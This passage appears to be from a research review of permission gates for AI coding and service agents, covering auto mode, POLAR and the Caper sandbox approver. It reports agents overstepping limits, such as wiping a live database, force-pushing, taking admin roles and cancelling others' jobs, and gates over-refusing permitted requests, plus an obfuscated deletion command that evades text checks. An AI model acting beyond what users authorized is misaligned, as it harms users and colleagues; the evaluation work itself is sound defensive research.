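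A company that can't cut its agents off from the outside can hold their outgoing forms and messages for, say, a day, so that a person can cancel a bad one before anyone reacts to it. The delay is useful only if somebody looks at the queue. Anthropic had a record of the police tip from the evening the model sent it, but nobody found the record for 72 days.

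## Impact and permission are separate questions

A gate that correctly predicted every consequence of a call would still need to establish whether the user wanted them. People who call an action "dangerous" may mean that its effect is large, that its effect is bad, or that the agent had no permission to take it. All three were true when an agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing, but in other cases only some of them are.

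| Action | Size of the effect | Good or bad for the user | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a million expired records that the user has listed | Large | Good | Yes |
| Delete a production table that the user mistakes for a test copy | Large | Bad | Yes |
| Repair a company's broken backups while fixing something else | Large | Good | No |
| Cancel a colleague's computing job in place of the user's own | Small | Bad | No |

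A gate that checked only size would stop the first three actions and allow the fourth. One that checked only what the user had asked for would allow the deletion of the production table. In about a third of the 682 tasks that Wu and colleagues took from the SABER benchmark, the user makes this kind of mistake, explicitly asking for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous.

### The vase and the omelette

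In the two examples from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot can break a vase to save time or break eggs to make an omelette. Their weighted penalty is meant to prevent only the first. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5, the time saved is worth 1 unit of reward, and the omelette is worth 50. If the weight β is 10, the penalty for each breakage is 5 units. The robot would lose 4 units overall by breaking the vase, so it goes around. It would gain 45 by making the omelette, so it breaks the eggs. Any β between 2 and 100 produces the same behaviour.

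This works only if the rewards reflect what people want. If a careless designer makes the time saved worth 60 units, no single β both protects the vase and allows the omelette. The formula also has no term for permission. If the eggs belong to a neighbour, or the user wants to keep them for tomorrow, the reward and the deviation are unchanged, and the robot still breaks them. The designer could add a penalty for each such case, but measuring impact was meant partly to avoid a long list of prohibitions.

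The reward is even less precise for a software agent. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Its user would probably type a sentence rather than assign each file a number of units, so a gate has to infer from that sentence which deletions the task includes.

### The same refund, allowed and forbidden

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied permission while keeping impact fixed. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation with identical arguments in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, an agent may issue a refund while someone's delegated authority is active, but not after a manager has revoked it. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts and agreed on 186.

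The same amount of money moves in all four contexts. A gate with a perfect measure of impact and no other information would return the same result in each, and that result would be wrong in two of the four. Similarly, a category of effect can't distinguish between actions within it that differ in impact.

The researchers tested eight gates on 160 of these cases, half of them permitted. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the text of a refund is harmful. Two other gates, Qwen3.5-27B (a general language model) and gpt-oss-safeguard (which applies a written policy), judged all 160 cases correctly. Language models can therefore judge permission well when given both the rule and the evidence.

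Longer chains of permission led to more errors. On 1,215 requests taken from published access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one of the requests it refused, an employee asked to see an expense she had submitted.

### What counts as consent

Users of coding agents rarely state their permissions as a policy, so a gate has to infer them from ordinary speech. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or change shared infrastructure. But it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to an action of that extent.

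One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes awaiting review). A force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, is one way to do that, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. Since auto mode missed only about nine of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's test (17%), this pattern may come from a handful of cases. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

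Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that read the agent's calls but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the other versions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the messages, the classifier could assess how dangerous a call looked but not whether the user had requested it.

The extent of an action still matters when judging consent, because the gate has to compare what the user agreed to with what the call would do. In an incident Anthropic reported in August 2026, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Estimating the impact would not have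 helped there, because cancelling either job is the same kind of small change.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a definition that combines the two judgements. If A is the set of actions that the user has authorized, explicitly or implicitly, then an agent overreaches when

its action is outside A, and the action changes something or reads sensitive data.

Under this definition, size is only a yes-or-no condition, so deleting one unrelated file is overreach, and so is deleting a thousand. Reading a private key also counts, even though it changes no files.

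They also tested how much an explicit statement of consent affects an agent. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code then attempted both versions with three models and no gate.

| Model | Overreach with the paragraph | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
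| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The files and the damage the agent could do to them were the same in both versions. But the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and in a larger set that also varied other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the paragraph, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6%.

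### Grading severity and request separately

Anthropic rated impact and permission separately when it compared auto mode with manual approval. A model graded actions in recorded sessions from May and June 2026 for severity and, on a second scale from 0 to 10, for how explicitly the user had asked for them. An agent that deletes production data would score high on severity whether or not its user had ordered the deletion.

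Anthropic used the second scale to count only harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap between manual approval (6.3% of sessions) and auto mode (2.4%) held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Many of the harmful actions in the manual sessions had presumably passed an approval prompt or a rule the user had set up. The second scale measures what the user asked for, so clicking "approve" doesn't by itself count as requesting the action. That seems right, because a click gives the agent formal permission but is weak evidence that the user wanted the result. Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused dangerous commands.

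The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic published no session counts.

Selecting sessions by flag could produce the gap by itself. Suppose each mode had 24 sessions with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite the equal number of harmful sessions. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

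### A test with similar targets

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The 128 prompts covered four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied in how specific the wording was, how many targets it might match, and whether the agent was working in a low-risk or high-risk environment. A user might ask the agent to cancel one job by name, or only remark that "those stale items could use attention". The researchers decided in advance which targets each prompt authorized, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment.

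Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unauthorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

This is far higher than Anthropic's 17% mainly because the cases were different. Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work, and each was included because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with nearly identical names. Their figure also includes actions the classifier never judged. Among the 160 it did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones. They describe their result as a stress test, not a contradiction of Anthropic's figure, and neither number is an estimate for all users.

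The blocked actions are just as informative as the missed ones.

| Environment | Unauthorized actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High risk | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Both | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, as a gate that responds to impact should. But it blocked authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones, so on this test its decisions were almost unrelated to permission. The number of blocked authorized actions is somewhat inflated because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command, and each attempt counted separately. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

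The test used one model, simulated tools and a single run per prompt, and measured auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects.

### When agents guess

In July, several of the same researchers studied what agents do with vague requests when there is no gate. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks and ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of model and agent software. The agents went beyond the request or acted on the wrong target in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

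The researchers changed the wording of each request but kept the environment and the correct action the same. The table shows how often an agent that acted did what the user wanted and nothing more.

| What the wording changed | Clearest or least risky version | Vaguest or most risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Which object the user meant | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What the user wanted done | 50.9% | 29.4% |
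| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Agents were much worse at choosing a target when the request described it vaguely, as in "the old one". They were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect other people, acting in 64.0% of those runs and in 65.5% of runs where the damage would stay contained. They asked more questions when the target was unclear, probably because there is an obvious question to ask, such as "Which branch do you mean?", and there isn't one when the potential loss is large.

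Agents also went beyond the authorized scope more often when the task involved settings that many services share, such as traffic routing or alerts. They did so in 60% to 77% of those runs, compared with 14% to 38% of runs where the task was to change a single object, such as a branch or a build file. Someone who asks for a change to one service may not realize that the setting also controls the others.

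### What a better estimate of impact can repair

Better estimates of impact would help most with those shared settings. If a gate can establish that a change meant for one service would affect 30, it can stop the change or tell the user. The text of Wu and colleagues' build command likewise doesn't show what it will delete. When they gave an automated approver a record of each command's effects, it blocked 1.0% of harmless commands in a matched test, down from 61.8%. The approver still had to read the user's request, because deleting the same files can be the purpose of one task and do serious damage in another.

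Estimating impact helps much less when an agent picks the wrong one of two similar targets, or when a gate treats a vague remark as consent. If at least five of auto mode's roughly nine misses were errors about consent, correcting every other error would still leave a miss rate of about 10%. A more precise description of an action's extent might prevent some of those five by making it obvious that the action doesn't match the user's words, but only if the gate compares the description with those words.

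A gate should ask the user when p × L > k, where p is the probability that the action is unwanted, L is the loss if it is, and k is the cost of an interruption. An estimate of impact gives L, while evidence of permission changes p. Suppose an agent is about to delete 14 branches from a server, restoring them would cost $200 in work, and an interruption costs $1. If the user listed the 14 branches, p might be 0.1%, so the expected loss is 20 cents and the agent can proceed. If the user only said "clean up old branches", p might be 20%, so the expected loss is $40 and the gate should ask. But if the server keeps deleted branches and restoring them costs $2, the expected loss is 40 cents even with the vague request, and the agent can proceed.

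If a reliable assessment finds that an action does little harm, the exact scope of permission may not matter. This doesn't apply to reading someone's private messages or using a password the agent happened to find, because the objection is to the access itself and the harm is hard to quantify.

A user's consent doesn't settle whether an action is acceptable to the organization. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a user can approve an action that the automated reviewer has refused. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then examines the action again, and it can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

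A gate can also use its estimate of impact to get clearer consent. A user is likely to approve "May I delete the branches?" as quickly as any other prompt. "Do you mean the three branches on your computer, or also the 14 on the server, four of which belong to colleagues?" takes a little longer to answer, but the answer shows which deletions the user has authorized.

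## Refining a category with arguments, current state and a recovery plan

A gate must count the branches on the server and look up their owners before it can ask about 14 branches, four of which belong to colleagues. Several systems start with an effect category, then gather facts like these about the particular call and use them to make the rating stricter or more lenient.

### Safe forms of a risky command

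The command `find` lists files that match a description, such as every log file older than a month. With `-delete` added, it deletes them. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code treated ordinary `find` commands as reads and ran them without asking. It required approval if the arguments included `-delete`, or `-exec`, which runs another command on each file found. It also required approval for commands like `find *`, because the computer replaces the star with the names of files in the folder, one of which could be `-delete`.

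Arguments can also make a command more dangerous than it looks. The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the folder that the variable DIR refers to, but if DIR is blank, it tries to delete everything on the disk. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* includes this form among the deletions that an allow rule can't approve in advance.

Waghmare and Sufi propose that each tool start with the class of its broadest effect, and that a rule lower that class only for a form it describes exactly. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the strict class applies. Lowering the class whenever no dangerous keyword appears is unreliable, because people can write the same command in many ways. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which tries to delete the whole disk although the text `rm -rf` never appears. Listing safe forms is safer than listing dangerous ones, because an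 omission then leads to a needless question from the gate instead of letting a harmful command through.

Even a rule that seems narrow may cover too much, such as one that classes every command beginning with SELECT in SQL, the usual database language, as a read. These commands normally retrieve data, but they can also call functions, and `SELECT close_inactive_accounts();` might close thousands of accounts. According to *Function Volatility Categories* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a function of the default kind "can do anything, including modifying the database". A function's author can declare it to be of a more limited kind, but this declaration is another label that may be wrong.

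It is safer to base the lower rating on what the database will permit than on the first word of the query. A gate can run the query in a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL refuses commands that change, create or drop ordinary tables. The gate must also reject text that contains several commands, since one of them could end the transaction. Read-only mode still allows some writes to disk and doesn't limit what the agent can read.

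Waghmare and Sufi wrote 58 rules, covering 40 tools, that lower the class of a call. Their software gave the expected class in all 738 test cases. The expected classes came from the same rules, so this result shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right.

### Checking for unsaved work

The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last recorded version. It does little harm if the developer has recorded everything, but it may erase a day's work if they haven't. The arguments are identical in both cases, so the gate has to check the project for unrecorded changes.

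Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status`, which changes nothing, and reports to the classifier whether there are modified files or new files that Git isn't tracking yet. The classifier needs this report because it normally doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands. Without this information, it treats the command as destructive.

Anthropic hasn't published error rates for this check alone. It did report a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the project and who can see it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate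 fell from 12% to 7%. Several changes contributed to this, and Anthropic doesn't report how many more harmless actions the new version blocked.

A check like this covers only part of the state. By default, `git status` doesn't list files that Git is set to ignore, which often include local settings and passwords. Deleting the whole folder would delete those files too. The check also doesn't show whether the change to a modified file is a day's work or a stray blank line.

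### Where a push will land

A `git push` sends recorded changes to another copy of the project, usually on a server. Pushing confidential code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it. In August 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

The check may be less thorough than this suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name indicate otherwise, or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. The classifier doesn't receive command output, so it doesn't get the result if the agent looks up the repository's visibility. It could therefore treat a public repository with an unremarkable name as private.

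Auto mode thus makes a cautious assumption about unrecorded work and a lenient one about visibility. The lenient assumption prevents many false blocks, since coding agents push changes constantly. Anthropic limits the risk by having the classifier block passwords and personal data even from private repositories, where other confidential material is allowed.

Some rules combine arguments with the history of a session. The command `git commit --amend` replaces the latest recorded version of a project. Auto mode blocks it if the agent didn't create that version in the current session, or if someone has already pushed it to a server, where colleagues may have built on it. If the agent created the version and is only rewording its description, the command can go ahead.

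### A copy made before the call

A gate can also make an action reversible before allowing or blocking it. If software saves a copy of a file before the agent overwrites it, someone can undo an overwrite that would otherwise have been permanent.

Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower a tool's class on this basis if it specifies what the software saves, how to restore it, and how long the copy will last. If the software can't confirm before the call that the copy exists, the original, stricter class applies. In all 12 trials where no copy was available, the rating returned to "irreversible" and the edit did not go ahead.

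The confirmation matters because, without it, the gate may treat an overwrite as recoverable when the copy is unusable. Suppose 5% of an agent's overwrites are mistakes. Each mistake costs $200 without a usable copy and $2 with one, and interrupting the user costs $1. If every copy works, the expected loss per overwrite is 10 cents, so the gate shouldn't interrupt. If a fifth of the copies are unusable and this goes undetected, the expected loss is $2.08, so the gate should interrupt. Interrupting is worthwhile once more than about 9% of the copies are unusable.

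Preparation also helps in only some cases. In the recorded sessions that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of these edits met the conditions for relying on a saved copy.

### POLAR and its list of what undoes what

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate that combines these kinds of facts. Before an agent's call changes anything, the gate looks for a sequence of later calls that would undo it. If it can't find an acceptable one, it blocks the call.

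The search relies on a list written by hand. For each tool that can change something, a person called the curator uses one of five tiers to record how its effect can be undone. The curator also gives each entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1.

| Tier | What the entry means | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses the effect | w |
| 2 | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
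| 3 | Another tool makes up for the effect at a known kind of loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| 4 | The tool uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher | 0 |
| 5 | The effect reaches someone outside, as when the tool sends an email | 0 |

POLAR also keeps a record of the current state, such as which flights are in a reservation. It rebuilds this record at every turn from the database and the calls that have already run, so the record doesn't depend on what a language model believes. The search then works as follows:

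1. Starting with the last proposed call and working backwards, it looks up the possible undo steps for each one.
2. It checks any conditions against the current state and combines the steps into complete undo sequences.
3. It scores each sequence.
4. It discards sequences that score below 0.80 and chooses the one with the smallest total loss from the rest. If none is left, it blocks the call and reports which step was responsible.

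The score of an undo sequence π is that of its weakest step:

score(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π,

where φ(u) is the score of step u from the table. A single step that nobody can undo therefore reduces the whole score to zero.

### A flight with a cancellation fee

Suppose an agent wants to book a $400 flight, and cancelling it would cost $40. Cancellation belongs in tier 3 because the customer doesn't get all the money back. If the curator expresses the loss as a share of the fare, it is 0.10. With a weight of 0.95, the score is

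0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855,

which is above 0.80, so POLAR allows the booking. At this weight, it would accept a fee of up to about $63. The table adds some variations, all with invented weights.

| Proposed calls | Scores of the undo steps | Weakest step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight with a $40 fee | 0.855 | 0.855 | Allow |
| Book a flight with a $100 fee | 0.713 | 0.713 | Block |
| Book with a $40 fee and add a bag | 0.855, 0.99 | 0.855 | Allow |
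| Book with a $40 fee, add a bag and email a travel certificate | 0.855, 0.99, 0 | 0 | Block |
| Book ten flights, each with a $40 fee | 0.855 ten times | 0.855 | Allow |

Cancelling all ten flights would cost $400, but the weakest step would score no lower than before. The score also doesn't account for the size of the fare. A $4,000 fee on a $40,000 charter flight is also a loss of 0.10, so POLAR would allow that booking too.

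The example is also more precise than POLAR normally is. The curator sets one loss for each kind of cost in advance, and POLAR doesn't look up the fee for a particular booking. If a single entry covers all cancellations, the flights with the $40 and $100 fees receive the same score. Kang and colleagues found only four scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81) among 979 undo plans that POLAR accepted, so in practice the score works more like a small set of categories than a continuous measure.

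The threshold can greatly affect how many decisions pass. In a separate run, the researchers recorded decisions for which POLAR had found at least one undo sequence. Among the airline decisions, 37% had a sequence that scored at least 0.80, but only 18% had one that scored at least 0.85. All the retail decisions passed at both thresholds.

### Six models and three kinds of customer service

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent earns a reward for completing the task correctly. Each of six models attempted 50 tasks in each domain three times, with and without POLAR.

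| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change: airline | Change: retail | Change: telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

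The average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse.

Some of these gains are uncertain because technical errors ended many runs, especially with Llama and Gemini. The researchers also compared only attempts at the same tasks that had finished both with and without POLAR. In that comparison, Llama's airline gain fell from 0.18 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.11 to 0.07, while the gains of the other two weaker models rose slightly. Gemini's gain could be due to chance, and Llama's small gain in retail disappeared.

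A higher reward doesn't show that POLAR prevented harm. A failed task gets zero reward whether the agent left the customer's booking alone or cancelled the wrong flight, so a gate that blocked the cancellation could prevent a lot of harm without changing the reward. The gate could also raise the reward just by making an error-prone agent make fewer changes, which would leave more bookings in the right state.

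One of the researchers' tests supports this second explanation. They restricted Qwen3-8B's gate to tier 1, which has no entries in the airline list. The gate then blocked nearly every call that would have changed something, and reward rose by 0.087. With tiers 1 to 3, reward rose by 0.080. These results come from separate runs and the difference is well within chance, but they provide no evidence that searching for an undo sequence worked better than refusing almost everything.

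The blocked calls in retail point to a different problem, which is that POLAR's score measures whether an action can be undone but not whether anyone authorized it. POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it treated as having effects outside the system. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times, though customers had probably asked for many of them.

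The researchers also compared POLAR with an adapted version of InferAct, an existing method in which a language model reviews the proposed call and the conversation. POLAR did better for all six models in the airline domain, but the adapted InferAct did better for five of the six in retail. That would make sense if a customer's request matters more when the task is a return. The adapted version may not perform as well as the original InferAct.

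POLAR can also ask the customer for confirmation instead of blocking a call. It skips the question if any of the last three messages contains a word such as "ok", "confirm" or "please", which it treats as recent agreement. A customer who writes "Please tell me the fee first" would apparently count as having agreed. The researchers have no reliable results for this version.

### Who maintains the rules

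A gate that uses fixed labels needs one label per tool. These refined gates also need entries for particular arguments, conditions, losses and undo steps, and somebody has to keep them accurate.

Anthropic's record of changes to auto mode gives some idea of the work involved. Between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.261 of Claude Code, it added default blocking rules in at least seven releases. It also relaxed some rules. Auto mode initially blocked all direct pushes to a project's main branch, then allowed routine ones, and now allows direct pushes by default unless another rule applies. A company that uses auto mode has to supply the facts about its own systems, such as which servers it trusts.

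Yang's system has 170 rules that combine an action's type with its parameters. It gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang had corrected the rules before measuring this. The result shows that a maintainer can fix known errors, but it doesn't show how well the rules would handle new commands. On an earlier set of 300 scenarios, the system made the right decision in 95% of cases but assigned the right risk level in only 74%.

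Language models can draft new entries, but POLAR does not use them until a person has approved them. This is a sensible precaution, though people may not check the entries carefully if they approve them in batches, as Sufi did. Kang and colleagues did not measure how long their lists took to write or how many mistakes they contain.

New tools are another recurring burden. Waghmare and Sufi's gate treats an unknown tool as irreversible unless it has annotations from a trusted source. POLAR blocks any tool that changes something and has no entry, because it can't find a way to undo the change. These defaults are safe, but a company that installs a server with 40 unlisted tools may face a long series of blocked calls, and its engineers will be under pressure to add entries quickly.

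A partly completed entry is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the curator records that cancelling a flight makes up for booking it, but forgets that the booking uses up a single-use voucher. POLAR will find the cancellation, give it a good score and allow the booking. It also skips this search when a tool is described as read-only, so a wrong description would let a harmful call through unchecked.

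### Whether the undo path works

Kang and colleagues call an undo sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. POLAR never ran the sequences it found. It checked their conditions against the state before the proposed call and didn't predict the state afterwards, so it could miss, for example, that a booking would change the conditions for its own cancellation.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with the pending merge and the colleague's new row show that the concern is realistic. In both, the undo command did what it normally does, but something was still lost.

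A company could test each entry on a copy of its systems, and test it again whenever the tool changes. This would have exposed the problem with the merge if someone had thought to test the merge. But someone could still add a row between the agent's action and the attempt to undo it, so the undo procedure itself must check for later changes.

### One way back and the options lost

POLAR checks only for a path back to the previous state, so it doesn't count what else the agent can no longer do. This makes it narrower than relative reachability, which averages how much harder every other state has become to reach.

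Suppose a fare allows two changes of date, and an agent moves a customer's flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. The customer can still go back to Tuesday, so an undo path exists. But going back would use the last change, so the customer couldn't then switch to Thursday. Before the agent acted, the customer could have moved to Thursday and still had a change left. Relative reachability would count the lost options if the state description included the number of changes left. POLAR would count them only if the curator had listed them as a loss.

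POLAR is closer to the unreachability measure, which depends only on the way back to the baseline, and it has the same weakness in handling scale. Deleting one irreplaceable record and deleting a million both score zero. This doesn't matter for a gate that blocks both, but a person deciding whether to override the block needs to know the difference.

POLAR is, however, practical for a real database, where nobody could compute relative reachability, because it needs only a list and a record of the current state. It can also identify the step that caused a block. A company could add a budget to make up for part of what POLAR omits. With a $100 limit on possible cancellation fees, for example, the gate would allow two of the ten flights and ask about the third.

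## Running the action in isolation and judging what it did

The build command `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another. A finer category doesn't help much, because the arguments are identical and the effects depend on a file that anyone on the project may edit. A gate could read that file, but the instructions in it may start other programs, which the gate would have to read too.

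It is often simpler to run the command where it can't do lasting damage and look at what changed. People can already do this by hand with a Linux program called `try`. A user types `try` before a command, and the program runs it against a temporary layer over the real files, then reports the effects. *ShellVis* (2026), which presents a tool for writing command scripts, borrows this technique. Caper, a gate built by Wu and colleagues, does something similar for every shell command an agent proposes and bases its decision on the result.

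### How Caper reaches a decision

The agent works in a container, a closed environment that holds the project and the programs it needs. For each command, Caper goes through five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off. A tracing program records what the command asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
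3. It shortens this record to an effects report.
4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

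An allowed command runs only once, so a ten-minute build doesn't take twenty minutes.

The third step matters because the full record is long and mostly routine. On SABER, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report lists file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a password appears in the output, the report gives only its type.

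In one test, an agent ran a script whose stated purpose was to check a project's dependencies. The effects report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to contact three outside addresses. Neither the request nor the command suggested this, and the approver blocked the script. When one process reads a file and later sends or prints something, the report links the two events. This link suggests, but doesn't prove, that the process passed on what it had read.

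In another test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The tool copied the files to the right place but also replaced one source file with a short comment. Caper undid both changes and gave the reason. The agent then copied the files itself, which completed the task and left the source code intact.

### Harmful tasks and their harmless twins

A gate can prevent a lot of harm just by blocking more commands. To test whether Caper could recognise harm, Wu and colleagues built 102 harmful tasks from 13 small projects that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) created for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In each task, the user makes an ordinary request, but the code that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command but different code.

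A gate that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for both twins, so a large gap between their block rates must come from additional information.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gates on 682 tasks from SABER, which cover a wider range of harms, including leaks and weakened security, but have no twins. They compared Caper with six existing systems. One, CARE, checks commands against fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a language model. Another, YoloFS, shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash throughout.

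| Gate | Harmful commands blocked | Twins blocked | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% | 15.0% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 67.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% | 14.8% |
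| YoloFS | – | – | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The five gates that judge text blocked harmful commands and their twins at almost the same rate. Even though TS-Guard blocked 39% of all the commands it reviewed in this test, more tasks ended in harm with it than with no gate. Caper blocked most of the harmful commands and only one of the 102 twins. Eight harmful tasks still ended in harm with Caper, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

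Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring before using it, because it had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, 9.0% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and at least 16.0% with the other systems, so the correction doesn't explain Caper's lead.

They also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, without changing the agent or the model that made the decisions. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the paired test and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. This is good evidence that the effects report caused the drop, but weaker evidence about auto mode as Anthropic runs it, because the researchers had used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier.

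Suppose an agent makes 100 deletions, of which five are harmful. At the rates in the paired test, Caper would stop about four of the five harmful deletions and about one of the 95 harmless ones. Real work may be less clear-cut than the twins. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks. The agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% without a gate. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so many of these blocks were probably right, but the results don't show how many because the tasks have no twins.

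The extra time and money are modest. The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without an effects report. The sandbox adds about half a second when the approver allows a command and 1.5 seconds when it blocks one. A SABER task costs $0.019 in model fees with Caper, $0.017 with the same approver but no effects report, and $0.006 with no gate. Most of the added cost over having no gate therefore comes from consulting a second model.

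### Could a prediction do the same job?

Running every command in a sandbox takes some engineering, so a company might prefer to have a language model predict what a command will do. Wu and colleagues tested this too. Before each command ran, the model read the command and up to 16 files it referred to, then predicted its effects. The approver received this prediction instead of the effects report.

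| What the approver received besides the conversation | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation, and the four-task difference between them could easily be chance. But the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins, because a prediction did not establish what the code would do. The approver needs an observation to clear a harmless command, though a prediction can give it a reason for suspicion.

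The changed lines are useful mainly when a command overwrites a file. A list of changes makes a deletion obvious, but it may show an overwritten file only as a change in size. Without the changed lines, ten overwriting tasks ended in harm instead of three, while the number of harmful deletion tasks hardly changed.

When the approver received only the command and the effects report, without the user's request or the conversation, only one harmful task ended in harm and no twins were blocked. This is better than Caper's normal result. In this test, the damage always fell on a file that the request didn't mention, so the approver could recognise it without knowing what the user wanted. If a user might have asked for the deletion, the approver would need the request to decide whether the effect was authorised.

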